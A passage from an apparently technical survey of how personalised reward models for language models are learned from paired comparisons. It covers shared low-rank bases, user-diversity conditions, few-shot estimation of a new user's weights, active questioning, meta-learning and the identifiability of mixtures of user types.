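$$s^2\left(\frac{rd\,\log(\kappa m)}{c\,Nm}+\frac{r+\log(1/q)}{m'}\right)$$

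with probability at least $1-q$. Here $c$ measures how well the existing users' data cover the directions in which the newcomer's features vary, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any feature direction. The bound requires $m$ to be at least of order $d$, much like the sample-size condition in Park and colleagues' theorem.

In this bound, all $Nm$ observations help estimate the basis. Earlier analyses assumed only that the tasks are drawn at random from a population. Du and colleagues point out that this assumption alone cannot give such a result, because in some cases the error depends on the number of tasks however much data each one has. In the formality example, a random sample of 100 users has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody who cares about formality, and in that case further comparisons from the same users would not reveal the factor.

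The bound also assumes that the newcomer's weights are random and do not favour any combination of factors much more than the others. For a fixed newcomer, who may care only about the least well estimated combination, the first fraction becomes

$$\frac{r^2d\,\log(\kappa m)}{c\,Nm}+\frac{r^2}{c\,m}.$$

With 1,000 features, 5 factors and 500 users who each supply 1,000 observations, this raises the error due to the basis from 0.01 to 0.075, if we take $c=1$ and ignore logarithms and constants. The extra $r$ is the value of $1/\nu$ for an evenly spread population. For a fixed newcomer who cares about a rare factor, $1/\nu$ can be much larger than $r$.

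According to Du and colleagues, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan obtained a similar result under the stricter assumption that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also gave an efficient algorithm for Gaussian features and a lower bound on the error in the subspace.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to other models. They define an estimated representation's error on a task as the increase in loss when it replaces the true one, and compare the average error over the existing tasks with the worst-case error over the possible new tasks. *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning* (2024) uses a similar definition, calling the tasks $\nu$-diverse if the worst-case error is at most the average error divided by $\nu$. In the formality example, a basis without the formality factor has an average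 error of 0.01 and a worst-case error of 1, so $\nu$ can be no larger than 0.01. For linear regression, $\nu$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$.

Newcomers who resemble the existing users are easier to serve. Du and colleagues also analyse a fit that limits the size of the parameters instead of the rank. They assume that the newcomer's parameter vector is a Gaussian draw with the same second-moment matrix as the existing users' vectors, and they need no lower limit on $\nu$. Their error bound depends on an intrinsic rank, $\|\Theta\|_*^2/\|\Theta\|_F^2$, which is only 1.2 in the formality example, compared with a true rank of 2. However, the main terms of the bound shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, and they concern the average newcomer, who cares little about formality.

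A guarantee that covers every member of a population requires a sample that represents them all. In *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) explicitly assume that, for any domain in the population, a randomly drawn training domain has a large enough chance of being similar to it.

### A condition for finding the best response

So far, diversity among users has been necessary for recovering the whole basis. Kang claims that if a system only has to find each user's best response, a weaker form of diversity is necessary and sufficient for learning at the fastest possible rate.

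In Kang's online setting, a user from a fixed, finite set arrives in each round with a prompt. The system draws responses from a policy that favours high estimated rewards but keeps some randomness. The user chooses one, and the system refits the model to all the choices so far. If $a_u(x)$ is the user's best response and $\hat a_u(x)$ is the one with the highest estimated reward, the regret of an estimate is

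$$\mathcal G=\mathbb E\big[\,r_u(x,a_u(x))-r_u(x,\hat a_u(x))\,\big],$$

averaged over users and prompts. The total regret is the sum over all rounds. It includes only the cost of a wrong top-ranked response, not the cost of the random responses that users actually see. Users may therefore keep seeing inferior responses even if the total regret stays bounded.

Kang considers a set $\mathcal P$ of possible models, each consisting of a representation and the users' weights, and imposes two conditions:

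- C1: the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and the rewards depend on them continuously.
- C2: under every model in $\mathcal P$, each user has a unique best response to almost every prompt, and it beats all others by at least a fixed margin $\Delta_{\min}$.

If two models' rewards differ by less than $\Delta_{\min}/2$ everywhere, they recommend the same responses. Because of C1, we can cover $\mathcal P$ with finitely many neighbourhoods within which all models recommend the same responses, so there are only finitely many different sets of recommendations. An estimate's regret is therefore either zero or at least some positive number $\varepsilon_{\text{iso}}$.

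C2 is a strong condition because it applies to every model in $\mathcal P$, not just the true one. Gradually changing one model into another with different recommendations would produce a tie, or at least a very small margin, along the way. C2 rules this out, so models with different recommendations must form separate groups. The usual low-rank class, which contains all weights up to a certain length, violates C2 because it includes the model in which everyone is indifferent.

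To define diversity, take a true model $p$ and an alternative $q$ whose weights are within a distance $s$ of the true ones for every user, but whose recommendations have a regret of at least $\varepsilon_{\text{iso}}$. Let $g_p$ and $g_q$ be their representations, centred so that the average response to each prompt has the value zero. Kang's measure is the smallest value, over all such pairs, of

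$$\mathbb E\big[(g_q-g_p)^{\top}G_p\,(g_q-g_p)\big],$$

where $G_p$ is the second-moment matrix of the true weights. This is the average squared change in users' rewards if we replace the representation and keep the weights. "Decision-relevant diversity" holds if the measure stays above zero as $s$ shrinks. In other words, a change in the representation that affects recommendations must also have a noticeable effect on some users' rewards. According to Kang, it is sufficient for $G_p$ to have full rank for every model in $\mathcal P$.

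Theorem 4.4 states that under C1, C2 and this diversity condition, the total regret stays below a fixed number however many rounds follow. Theorem 4.5 concerns the case where diversity fails. For every learner that keeps its sampling probabilities within a fixed factor of a reference policy's, some model in $\mathcal P$ then gives a total regret of at least

$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}\,\varepsilon_{\text{iso}}}{8\,\Delta_{\max}}\,\log T$$

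after $T$ rounds, for large enough $T$. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is twice the largest possible reward in absolute value.

### The lower bound applies to no case

The offline version of Kang's result covers a dataset whose responses come from the reference policy. It requires on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to bring the expected regret below $\varepsilon$. It assumes C1 and C2 but not diversity, so it is unclear whether diversity is a separate condition.

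Diversity follows from C1 and C2. Suppose C1 and C2 hold but diversity fails. Then there is a sequence of pairs $(p_n,q_n)$ for which the distance between the weights and the diversity measure both tend to zero, while the regret stays at or above $\varepsilon_{\text{iso}}$. The average squared difference between the two models' rewards also tends to zero, because it is at most twice the diversity measure plus a term that tends to zero with the distance between the weights. By C1, some subsequence converges to a pair of models in $\mathcal P$. These two models give the same choice probabilities and therefore the same centred rewards, so they recommend the same responses and the regret is zero. But C2 makes regret a continuous function of the two models, so the regret of the limiting pair must be at least $\varepsilon_{\text{iso}}$, which is a contradiction.

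The steps all appear in Kang's appendices. A lemma for the offline theorem shows that, under C1 and C2 alone, every model with wrong recommendations has a noticeably higher loss. The theorem behind the online results proves that this property is equivalent to diversity, so diversity always holds under C1 and C2. Theorem 4.5 is therefore formally correct but applies to no case, so it does not establish that diversity is necessary. The diversity assumption in Theorem 4.4 and the full-rank condition on $G_p$ are both redundant.

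This makes sense because Kang measures regret on the same users who supply the data. A factor that none of them cares about doesn't affect their best responses.

Diversity matters again for a newcomer who cares about such a factor. Two models could agree for every existing user but disagree about the best response for this newcomer. Data from existing users could never distinguish the two models, so under at least one of them, the system would keep making poor recommendations until it had data from the newcomer or similar people. A lower bound for this case would be closer to the impossibility result of Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan.

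### Why the logarithmic rate is possible

A requirement of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons is consistent with the earlier bounds, in which the squared error of the rewards falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of data, because it is easier to choose between separate possibilities than to estimate a number. If a coin is known to come up heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time, the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of tosses. But if the probability of heads could be anything, estimating it to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses.

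Under C1 and C2, the learner only has to choose between finitely many sets of recommendations. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest increase in average log-loss among models with wrong recommendations, or 1 if that is smaller. For pairs of responses and rewards between $-b$ and $b$, Kang shows that an exact fit to $n$ comparisons gives a wrong recommendation to some user on some prompts with probability at most

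$$2\,\mathcal N_\gamma\,e^{-c_\gamma n},\qquad c_\gamma=\frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2+2b)^2},$$

where $\mathcal N_\gamma$ is the number of models needed to approximate all the others to within $\gamma/32$. (Prompts that almost never occur do not count.) An expected regret of $\varepsilon$ therefore means that the recommendations are very probably all correct, not that the estimated rewards are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. Kang also proves that no method can improve on the logarithmic dependence, provided that at least two models in the set lead to different recommendations.

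Diversity among users affects the constants, which can be enormous. In the example of the 500 users, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the rewards of the two responses in each pair differ by 1. A model that replaces formality with an unrelated factor makes the right prediction on half of the formality users' pairs and the opposite prediction on the other half. This raises those users' average loss by 0.23, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.12 if half of the users care about formality, and at most 0.0023 if 1 per cent do. Since $c_\gamma$ depends on $\gamma^2$, the smaller share makes it 2,500 times smaller.

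A count of the basis and the weights suggests that the models have about 3,000 free numbers. If so, the bound becomes informative only after about a billion comparisons with an even split, and after about 5 trillion if 1 per cent of users care about formality. After that, reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes only another 160,000 comparisons in the first case and 400 million in the second. These figures are rough, and the constants in the proof are not optimized, so the actual requirement may be far lower. Even so, the term $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is a poor guide to how much data a system needs before its recommendations become reliable.

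### What the simulations test

Kang's online simulation has 10 users, 10 factors, and prompts and responses described by 5 numbers each. The features are the products of these numbers, so there are 25 of them. The simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with three settings of the parameter $\eta$, which controls how strongly the sampling policy favours high estimated rewards:

| $\eta$ | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | After 400,000 rounds | Last round with regret |
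|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Most of the regret occurred early, which is consistent with a bounded total. If regret had been proportional to $\log T$ from the start, it would have risen by about 6 per cent in the second half, but the largest rise was 0.7 per cent. However, each setting was run only once, and with $\eta=1$ the system still made a wrong recommendation near the end. The runs therefore do not rule out slow growth in regret after a large initial increase.

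The simulation also provides no evidence that sharing a basis saves data. Any 10 users' parameter vectors span at most 10 dimensions, so a limit of 10 factors does not restrict the model. There are 250 unknowns in total whether the users are fitted jointly or separately. Each simulated user made about 40,000 comparisons, far more than a real user would provide.

In the offline simulations, Kang used 10, 50 and 100 users and up to 100,000 comparisons in total. Average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons in all three cases, as the theory predicts. The limit of 10 factors reduces the number of unknowns for the larger groups, from 1,250 to 650 for 50 users and from 2,500 to 1,150 for 100. Kang constructed the examples so that every user's best response beat the runner-up by at least a set margin. Kang did not report a run in which the users lacked diversity.

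## Learning a new user's weights

Suppose a developer has estimated the basis from existing users and holds it fixed while a new user answers $m$ comparisons. The estimated basis $\hat B$ turns each pair's feature difference into $r$ factor differences, $z_i=\hat B^{\top}\Delta_i$. If the basis is right, the new user picks the first response with probability $\sigma(z_i\cdot w)$, where $w$ is the vector of that user's weights. Estimating $w$ is an ordinary logistic regression with $r$ coefficients instead of $d$. Its loss is convex, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point, unlike in the joint fit.

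### Two sources of error

Let $\theta$ be the newcomer's true vector and let $\hat B$ have orthonormal columns. Suppose the features of the compared pairs are uncorrelated with variance 1, so that the squared length of an error vector is the mean squared error in reward differences. By Pythagoras' theorem, an estimate $\hat w$ has the squared error

$$\|\hat B\hat w-\theta\|^2=\underbrace{\|(I-\hat B\hat B^{\top})\theta\|^2}_{\text{basis error}}+\underbrace{\|\hat w-\hat B^{\top}\theta\|^2}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

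The basis error is the part of the reward that no combination of the estimated factors can express. It is at most $\|\theta\|^2\sin^2\omega$, where $\omega$ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. More answers from this user cannot reduce it while the basis stays fixed.

The estimation error is of order $r/m$, divided by the curvature of the logistic loss. The two errors interact slightly, because the missing part of the reward acts as extra noise and pulls the fitted weights towards zero. If that part has variance $s^2$, the weights shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, or about 2 per cent when $s^2=0.1$.

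For an example with five factors, let a typical reward difference be 1, so that predicting indifference on every pair has a squared error of 1. The average curvature is then about 0.2. The last column assumes that we know how widely weights vary in the population and use this as a prior:

| Comparisons | $r/m$ | Estimation error, no prior | Estimation error, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | No finite estimate | 0.83 |
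| 20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These figures are large-sample approximations and are probably optimistic for small $m$. Even so, they show that fitting the weights to 20 comparisons without a prior gives a larger error than using no comparisons at all. If the basis misses a tenth of the user's squared reward, the error in every row rises by about 0.1, which is a third of the total error after 100 comparisons and most of it after 1,000.

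### Fewer answers than factors

With five comparisons and five factors, some weights reproduce all the answers if the $z_i$ are linearly independent. Doubling those weights increases the likelihood, so it has no maximum. This can also happen when $m>r$. If a user answered 10 questions by tossing a coin, there would be a 50 per cent chance that some weights fit every answer.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|w-\bar w\|^2$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on $\bar w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

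$$\hat w-\bar w=\frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i-\sigma(z_i\cdot\hat w)\big)\,z_i .$$

The answers can therefore move the estimate only along combinations of the $z_i$. With three comparisons and five factors, the estimate keeps its prior value in at least two independent directions. In those directions, the model treats the newcomer as indifferent if $\bar w$ is zero, or as an average person if $\bar w$ is the population's average. Eldagla and colleagues take the second approach. They freeze the basis and the population term, and use 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs to fit only a personal deviation.

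With so few answers, the choice of basis also begins to matter. Dividing the caution factor by ten and multiplying its weights by ten leaves the likelihood unchanged but makes the penalty for the same preference a hundred times as large. Two equivalent bases can thus give different predictions for the same newcomer. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the length of the reward vector.

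Another solution is to penalise $\tfrac12(w-\bar w)^{\top}C^{-1}(w-\bar w)$, where $C$ is the population's covariance matrix of weights. The sum in the formula above is then multiplied by $C$ instead of $1/\beta$, so an answer about one factor can change the estimate for another. For example, if people who want detail usually also want worked examples, an answer about detail helps estimate both weights.

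### Guarantees for existing and new users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, bound the prediction error for both groups. In the version they analyse, each user has an ideal point in feature space and prefers responses close to it. The ideal points are weighted averages of $r$ prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the feature vectors of two responses, the difference in their squared distances from the ideal point is

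$$x_a^{\top}Mx_a-x_b^{\top}Mx_b+(x_a-x_b)^{\top}Qw .$$

The matrix $M$ defines a distance common to all users, and the $r$ columns of $Q$ act as a shared basis. The model is therefore low-rank plus a term that is the same for every user.

The theorems assume that:

- $r$ is smaller than both $N$ and $d$.
- The two items in each pair are independent draws from the uniform distribution on the unit sphere.
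- The parameters are bounded. Here, the size of $M$ is at most $d$ and each column of $Q$ has length at most $\sqrt d$.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has bounded slope, and the algorithm finds its exact minimum on the training data.

For existing users, the expected loss on new pairs then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+rd+rN}{Nm}} .$$

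Once $N$ is at least of order $d^2$, this is $\sqrt{r/m}$, so the number of comparisons per user has to grow with $r$ instead of $d$.

The second theorem concerns new users from the same population, who also answer $m$ comparisons each. Their average excess loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+r^2d}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac rm} .$$

As in the error split, the first term comes from the shared part of the model and the second from the newcomer's weights. The first term depends only on the number of existing users, so collecting more comparisons from each of them doesn't improve this guarantee. In Du and colleagues' bound, which assumed diverse users, all $Nm$ observations helped. PAL's theorems don't need a diversity assumption because they average over newcomers, so a rare taste that the model doesn't capture adds little to the bound.

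With 1,000 features, 5 factors and 500 users, the first term is about 45, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing this term below 1 would take over a million users, mainly because $M$ has $d^2$ parameters. The second term is 1 after 5 comparisons, 0.5 after 20 and 0.22 after 100. This term falls more slowly than $r/m$ because the proof does not use the curvature of the logistic loss.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it took about 40 comparisons per new user to reach accuracy comparable to that for existing users. The simulated users always chose the response closer to their ideal point, so their answers were more informative than those of real users. In another test, on Reddit summaries, a rule generated the labels so that a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and 10 comparisons, accuracy was 91.6 per cent for new users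 and 92.8 per cent for existing ones, but only one number had to be learned for each new user because the two weights sum to one.

These experiments support few-shot learning when new users fit the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prototypes does not work for new users whose preferences lie outside the range that the prototypes span.

### Choosing the questions

So far, the new user has compared whatever pairs happened to come up. We can learn more from the same number of comparisons by choosing the pairs.

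Suppose we know that Ben's weight on detail is 1 and that his weight on caution, $t$, lies between −1 and 1. We offer him one response that is a unit more cautious and another that is $c$ units more detailed. If he makes no mistakes, he picks the cautious one exactly when $t>c$. We start with $c=0$ and always set $c$ to the midpoint of the remaining interval, so each answer halves the interval. Ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length, while ten random values of $c$ leave a sixth of it on average.

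One answer can at most halve the possibilities, because a choice between two responses carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only if both choices are equally likely beforehand and the user makes no mistakes. If we can already predict the answer with 95 per cent confidence, it carries at most 0.29 bits. Noise reduces the information further. When Ben's reward difference is equally likely to be 1 or −1, his answer carries 0.16 bits, compared with 0.72 bits when the difference is equally likely to be 3 or −3.

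Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, turn the one-bit limit into a bound for every possible method of choosing questions. If the $r$ unknowns are uniformly distributed over a cube with sides of length 1, the mean squared error after $m$ answers is at least

$$\frac{r\,2^{-2m/r}}{2\pi e} .$$

For five unknowns, the error starts at 0.42 and cannot fall below 0.073 after 5 answers or 0.0011 after 20. In practice it will be far higher, because these lower bounds do not account for noise.

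Their main method asks questions whose two answers are equally likely under current beliefs, in the direction where the user's position is most uncertain. To bring the volume of the remaining uncertainty below a level $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

$$r\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{r^2}{\varepsilon k^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

questions, where $k$ measures how reliable the answers are. The first term corresponds to repeated halving and no method can avoid it. The second is a penalty for noise, and it dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. A small volume doesn't guarantee a small error either, since the remaining region may be long and thin.

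Canal and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users whose tastes in food were described by four numbers. Their methods were more accurate than asking random questions, even when the noise did not follow the logistic curve. But two earlier adaptive methods, which ignored noise when choosing questions, did worse than random questions combined with a Bayesian estimate.

Larger differences between responses are always more informative in the Bradley–Terry model, but this may not be true of people. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people also answer unreliably when the two items have too little in common to compare. Under their model, the items in the best pair are centred on the current estimate and differ moderately in the most uncertain direction.

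### Active questioning for language models

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply active questioning to low-rank rewards. After each answer, they refit the penalised regression with $\bar w=0$ and compute

$$H=\sum_i\psi(z_i\cdot\hat w)\,z_iz_i^{\top}+\beta I,$$

where $\psi$ is again the curvature of the logistic loss. The matrix $H$ measures how much information the answers so far contain about each direction. The next pair is the one with the largest $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$, meaning that its predicted reward difference is the most uncertain. The system can also write a suitable pair itself, by steering one response towards the most uncertain combination of factors and the other away from it. Unlike Canal and colleagues' main method, the rule doesn't require both answers to be about equally likely, so it can select a question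 whose answer is already fairly predictable.

In the experiments, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Most of the users were simulated. One dataset had 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short or formal responses, and a language model made their choices. After users had answered 5, 10 and 20 questions, the personalised responses beat the unpersonalised ones 77, 83 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively.

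Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which the system used to estimate their weights. They then made 15 more, each between a standard GPT-4o response and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is encouraging, especially since the basis came from simulated users. But the volunteers did not compare these versions with responses adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may come from tastes that most of them shared.

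A good prior may matter more than the choice of questions. The CAPE method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) first learns from complete profiles how preferences on different criteria are related. For a new user, it updates a probability distribution over a hidden vector and asks about the criterion expected to be most informative about that vector. After five questions, it predicts the user's preferences on criteria it never asked about.

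CAPE's responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning. The learned correlations accounted for most of the gain, and adaptive questions saved only about one question per conversation. Each user cared about two to four of 15 criteria, so random questions usually missed what mattered to them. However, users stated their preference on each criterion directly, and such an answer can convey more than one bit. Ordinary comparison data contain neither such answers nor the complete profiles CAPE needs for training.

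### Learning where to start

Another way to use the population is meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Meta Reward Modeling, which learns common starting weights $w_0$ together with the shared reward factors. During training, the algorithm takes a gradient step from $w_0$ on a tenth of a user's comparisons, then adjusts $w_0$ and the factors to reduce the loss on the other nine tenths, emphasizing users whose loss remains high. To find a new user's weights, it likewise takes one or a few gradient steps from $w_0$.

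A plain gradient step, like the penalised fit, moves the weights only along linear combinations of the $z_i$. The starting point $w_0$ therefore acts as the prior mean, and the weights do not change in directions without data. But a single step generally does not reach the new user's best-fitting weights, even with unlimited comparisons.

On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, the method predicted 64.9 per cent of new users' choices, compared with 64.2 per cent for one shared reward. Without meta-learning, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from fitting weights to each user. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001. Unless the factors take very large values, a step this small hardly changes anyone's reward, and the improvement would come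 mainly from better shared factors. Giving difficult users extra weight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent.

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, prove a convergence theorem for a related method, MAML-RLHF. Their tasks are languages instead of users, and they adapt all $d$ coefficients of a linear reward. Let $\theta_0^*$ be the best starting point, meaning the one with the lowest average loss after one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on each task. The algorithm's estimate $\hat\theta_0$ satisfies

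$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta_0-\theta_0^*\|\le\frac{2\alpha s}{\mu} .$$

Here $s^2$ bounds how much the gradient of the loss varies between tasks. The constant $\mu$ is small if the compared pairs cover some feature direction poorly or if the rewards can be large. The theorem requires good coverage in every task and a number of task draws proportional to $1/\alpha^4$. Halving $\alpha$, which also halves the bound, therefore takes 16 times as many draws.

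Applied to users, the theorem guarantees a nearly optimal starting point but not an accurate reward for any individual. Suppose half the population has Ana's taste for caution and the other half has Ben's equally strong dislike of it. By symmetry, the best starting point is neutral on caution. Even if the algorithm finds this point exactly, its reward is wrong for every user until they have answered some questions, and the theorem does not bound how many they need. Reducing $\alpha$ doesn't help, because as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best starting point becomes the single reward that best fits the pooled data.

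Lin and colleagues also analyze a variant that trains the language model directly on comparisons. For small enough $\alpha$, the meta-learned model adapts faster than the usual starting model. For it to adapt faster than a model trained on all languages together, the relative positions of the tasks' solutions must meet a further condition. In experiments with a 7.1-billion-parameter model, the meta-learned start gave higher win rates than joint training after 8,000 comparisons in each of three target languages, but lower win rates after 40,000.

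### How uncertain the weights are

Most of these methods produce a single estimate of the weights, however many questions the user has answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), instead represents each user's preferences by a Gaussian distribution. A neural network converts each answer into a mean and a variance for each dimension of a preference space. The method then averages the means, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For example, answers with means 1 and 0 and variances 1 and 4 combine to give a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.8.

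Each shared factor also has a Gaussian in this space. The closer the user's Gaussian is to a factor's, in both location and spread, the more weight that factor gets for the user. The network computes the weights directly from the user's answers, so it needs no further training for a new user.

The variance of the combined Gaussian falls with each answer, even if the answers conflict. For example, two answers with means of 5 and −5, each with a variance of 1, combine to give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The method can detect an inconsistent user only if the network assigns large variances to the individual answers.

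A second measure of uncertainty affects the predictions during training. If the factors' reward differences on a pair are $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_r$, the method computes

$$\mu=\sum_kw_k\delta_k,\qquad v=\sum_kw_k(\delta_k-\mu)^2$$

and predicts the choice with probability $\sigma\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$. This moves predictions towards 50 per cent when the factors disagree. With equal weights on two factors whose differences are 3 and −1, $\mu$ is 1 and $v$ is 4, so the prediction falls from 73 to 65 per cent.

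However, $v$ measures how mixed the user's tastes are, not how well we know them. It is zero when all the user's weight is on one factor, even if we estimated those weights from only five answers. For a user who cares equally about both factors, $v$ stays at 4 after a thousand answers. In contrast, $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ from the active procedure shrinks towards zero as the user answers more questions relevant to the pair.

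## Users who fall into unobserved types

Suppose each user belongs to one of $k$ types, and the dataset does not record which. How much we can learn about the types then depends on whether we know which comparisons came from the same person.

With pooled data, we don't. For two items $i$ and $j$ from a fixed list, we can observe only how often $i$ wins. If type $h$ makes up a share $p_h$ of the users and has the reward $r_h$, this win rate is

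$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_{h=1}^{k}p_h\,\sigma\big(r_h(i)-r_h(j)\big).$$

This is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse. One difficulty is that very different populations can have the same win rates.

### Counting the win rates

With two types and $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ unknown rewards once we fix its additive constant. The share of the first type is also unknown, so there are $2n-1$ unknowns in total. The data supply one win rate for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs:

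| Items | Unknowns | Win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With two types and four items, there are seven unknowns but only six win rates, so in general a whole curve of populations produces the same win rates. With $k$ types and $n$ items there are $kn-1$ unknowns, and the number of win rates first reaches this at $n=2k+1$, so three types need at least seven items and four types need at least nine. Even with enough items, the solution may not be unique, because the equations are nonlinear.

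### Different populations with the same win rates

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, give a counterexample that they credit to Oh and Shah and to Chierichetti and colleagues. Suppose users compare a response with a joke, a response with footnotes and a plain one. The table lists the rewards in that order for three populations, the last of which is a simple addition to their example:

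| Population | Half of the users | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Like both or neither | 2, 2, 0 | −2, −2, 0 |
| Like exactly one | 2, −2, 0 | −2, 2, 0 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every response wins exactly half of its comparisons in all three populations. Adding responses with a reward of 0 doesn't change this. Whenever two equally common types have opposite rewards, every win rate is 50 per cent, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. Even with unlimited pooled data, a developer could not tell whether jokes and footnotes appeal to the same people, to different people or to nobody.

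### What "generically identifiable" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. With two types and at least five items, the win rates determine both types' rewards and their shares, up to swapping the two labels, except on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Parameters drawn from a continuous distribution would fall in that set with probability zero.

The proof turns the win rates into a system of polynomial equations. Swapping the labels always gives a second solution. By a result from algebraic geometry, if a single suitable example has exactly two solutions, then so do almost all parameter values. The researchers used computer algebra software to check one example with five items and a 30–70 split, then added further items one at a time. Each new item adds two unknowns but at least five equations, which are linear once the other unknowns are known.

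The theorem does not guarantee the result for every split of the population. Populations with an exact 50–50 split together have measure zero, so the theorem allows all of them to be exceptions. Zhang and colleagues prove the result separately for a known 70–30 split and say that the same procedure can check other splits.

A more practical problem is that populations close to an exception can require enormous samples. Suppose 51 per cent of users give five items the rewards 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the other 49 per cent have exactly the opposite tastes. Everyone has strong preferences and picks their favourite over their least favourite 98 per cent of the time. But in every pair, the item the larger group prefers wins only 50.5 to 51.0 per cent of comparisons. A population whose users all share the same very weak preferences can reproduce all ten win rates to within 0.3 percentage points.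 Just reducing the standard error of one pair's win rate to 0.3 points takes about 28,000 comparisons of that pair.

The theorem also covers only two types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to more, but they leave this open, along with whether an algorithm can find the parameters in a reasonable time from a reasonable number of comparisons.

### Why longer rankings help

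If users pick the best of three responses instead of two, four items are enough for two types. Four items form four sets of three, and each set provides two independent rates, giving eight rates for the seven unknowns. In the example above, users choose the plain response from the three 43 per cent of the time in the first population, 12 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third, so these rates distinguish the populations.

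Full rankings provide even more information, because all the preferences in a ranking come from the same person. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier identifiability results for full rankings, including cases with more than two types.

Comparisons can provide similar information if we record who made them. Suppose each user compares the joke with the plain response, and the footnotes with the plain response. The joke and the footnotes both win or both lose for 79 per cent of users in the first population, 21 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. We can therefore tell the populations apart using two comparisons from each user, but not using any number of comparisons pooled without a record of who made them.

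### How many comparisons it takes to place a user

Suppose there are two equally common types whose rewards we already know, and we only need to find out which type a user belongs to. In every comparison, one type chooses the first option with probability 0.8, and the other type does so with probability 0.2. The natural rule is to go by the majority of the user's answers.

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities of a particular sequence of $m$ answers under the two types. The rule picks the more likely type, so its total chance of error is the sum of $\min(\tfrac12P,\tfrac12Q)$ over all sequences. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, which gives

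$$\text{chance of error}\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum\sqrt{PQ}\;=\;\tfrac12\big(2\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}\big)^m\;=\;0.5\times0.8^m .$$

| Comparisons | Bound | Exact chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

As in the earlier coin example, the error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, $m$, so having more types only slightly increases the number needed. If there are $k$ equally common types and any two differ at least this much, the bound becomes $\tfrac{k-1}{2}\times0.8^m$. With five types, it takes about 17 comparisons to bring the bound down to 5 per cent.

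Similar types are much harder to separate. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, getting the error bound down to 5 per cent takes 113 comparisons. If they are 0.8 and 0.2 on only a quarter of the pairs, and the types agree on the rest, it takes about 45 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. These figures also assume that we know the types' rewards, which we normally have to learn from the same data.

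### Clustering users by net wins

It is hard to group users who gave similar answers, because users rarely compare the same pairs of items. With 1,000 items, two users who each compare 480 random pairs have less than one pair in common on average.

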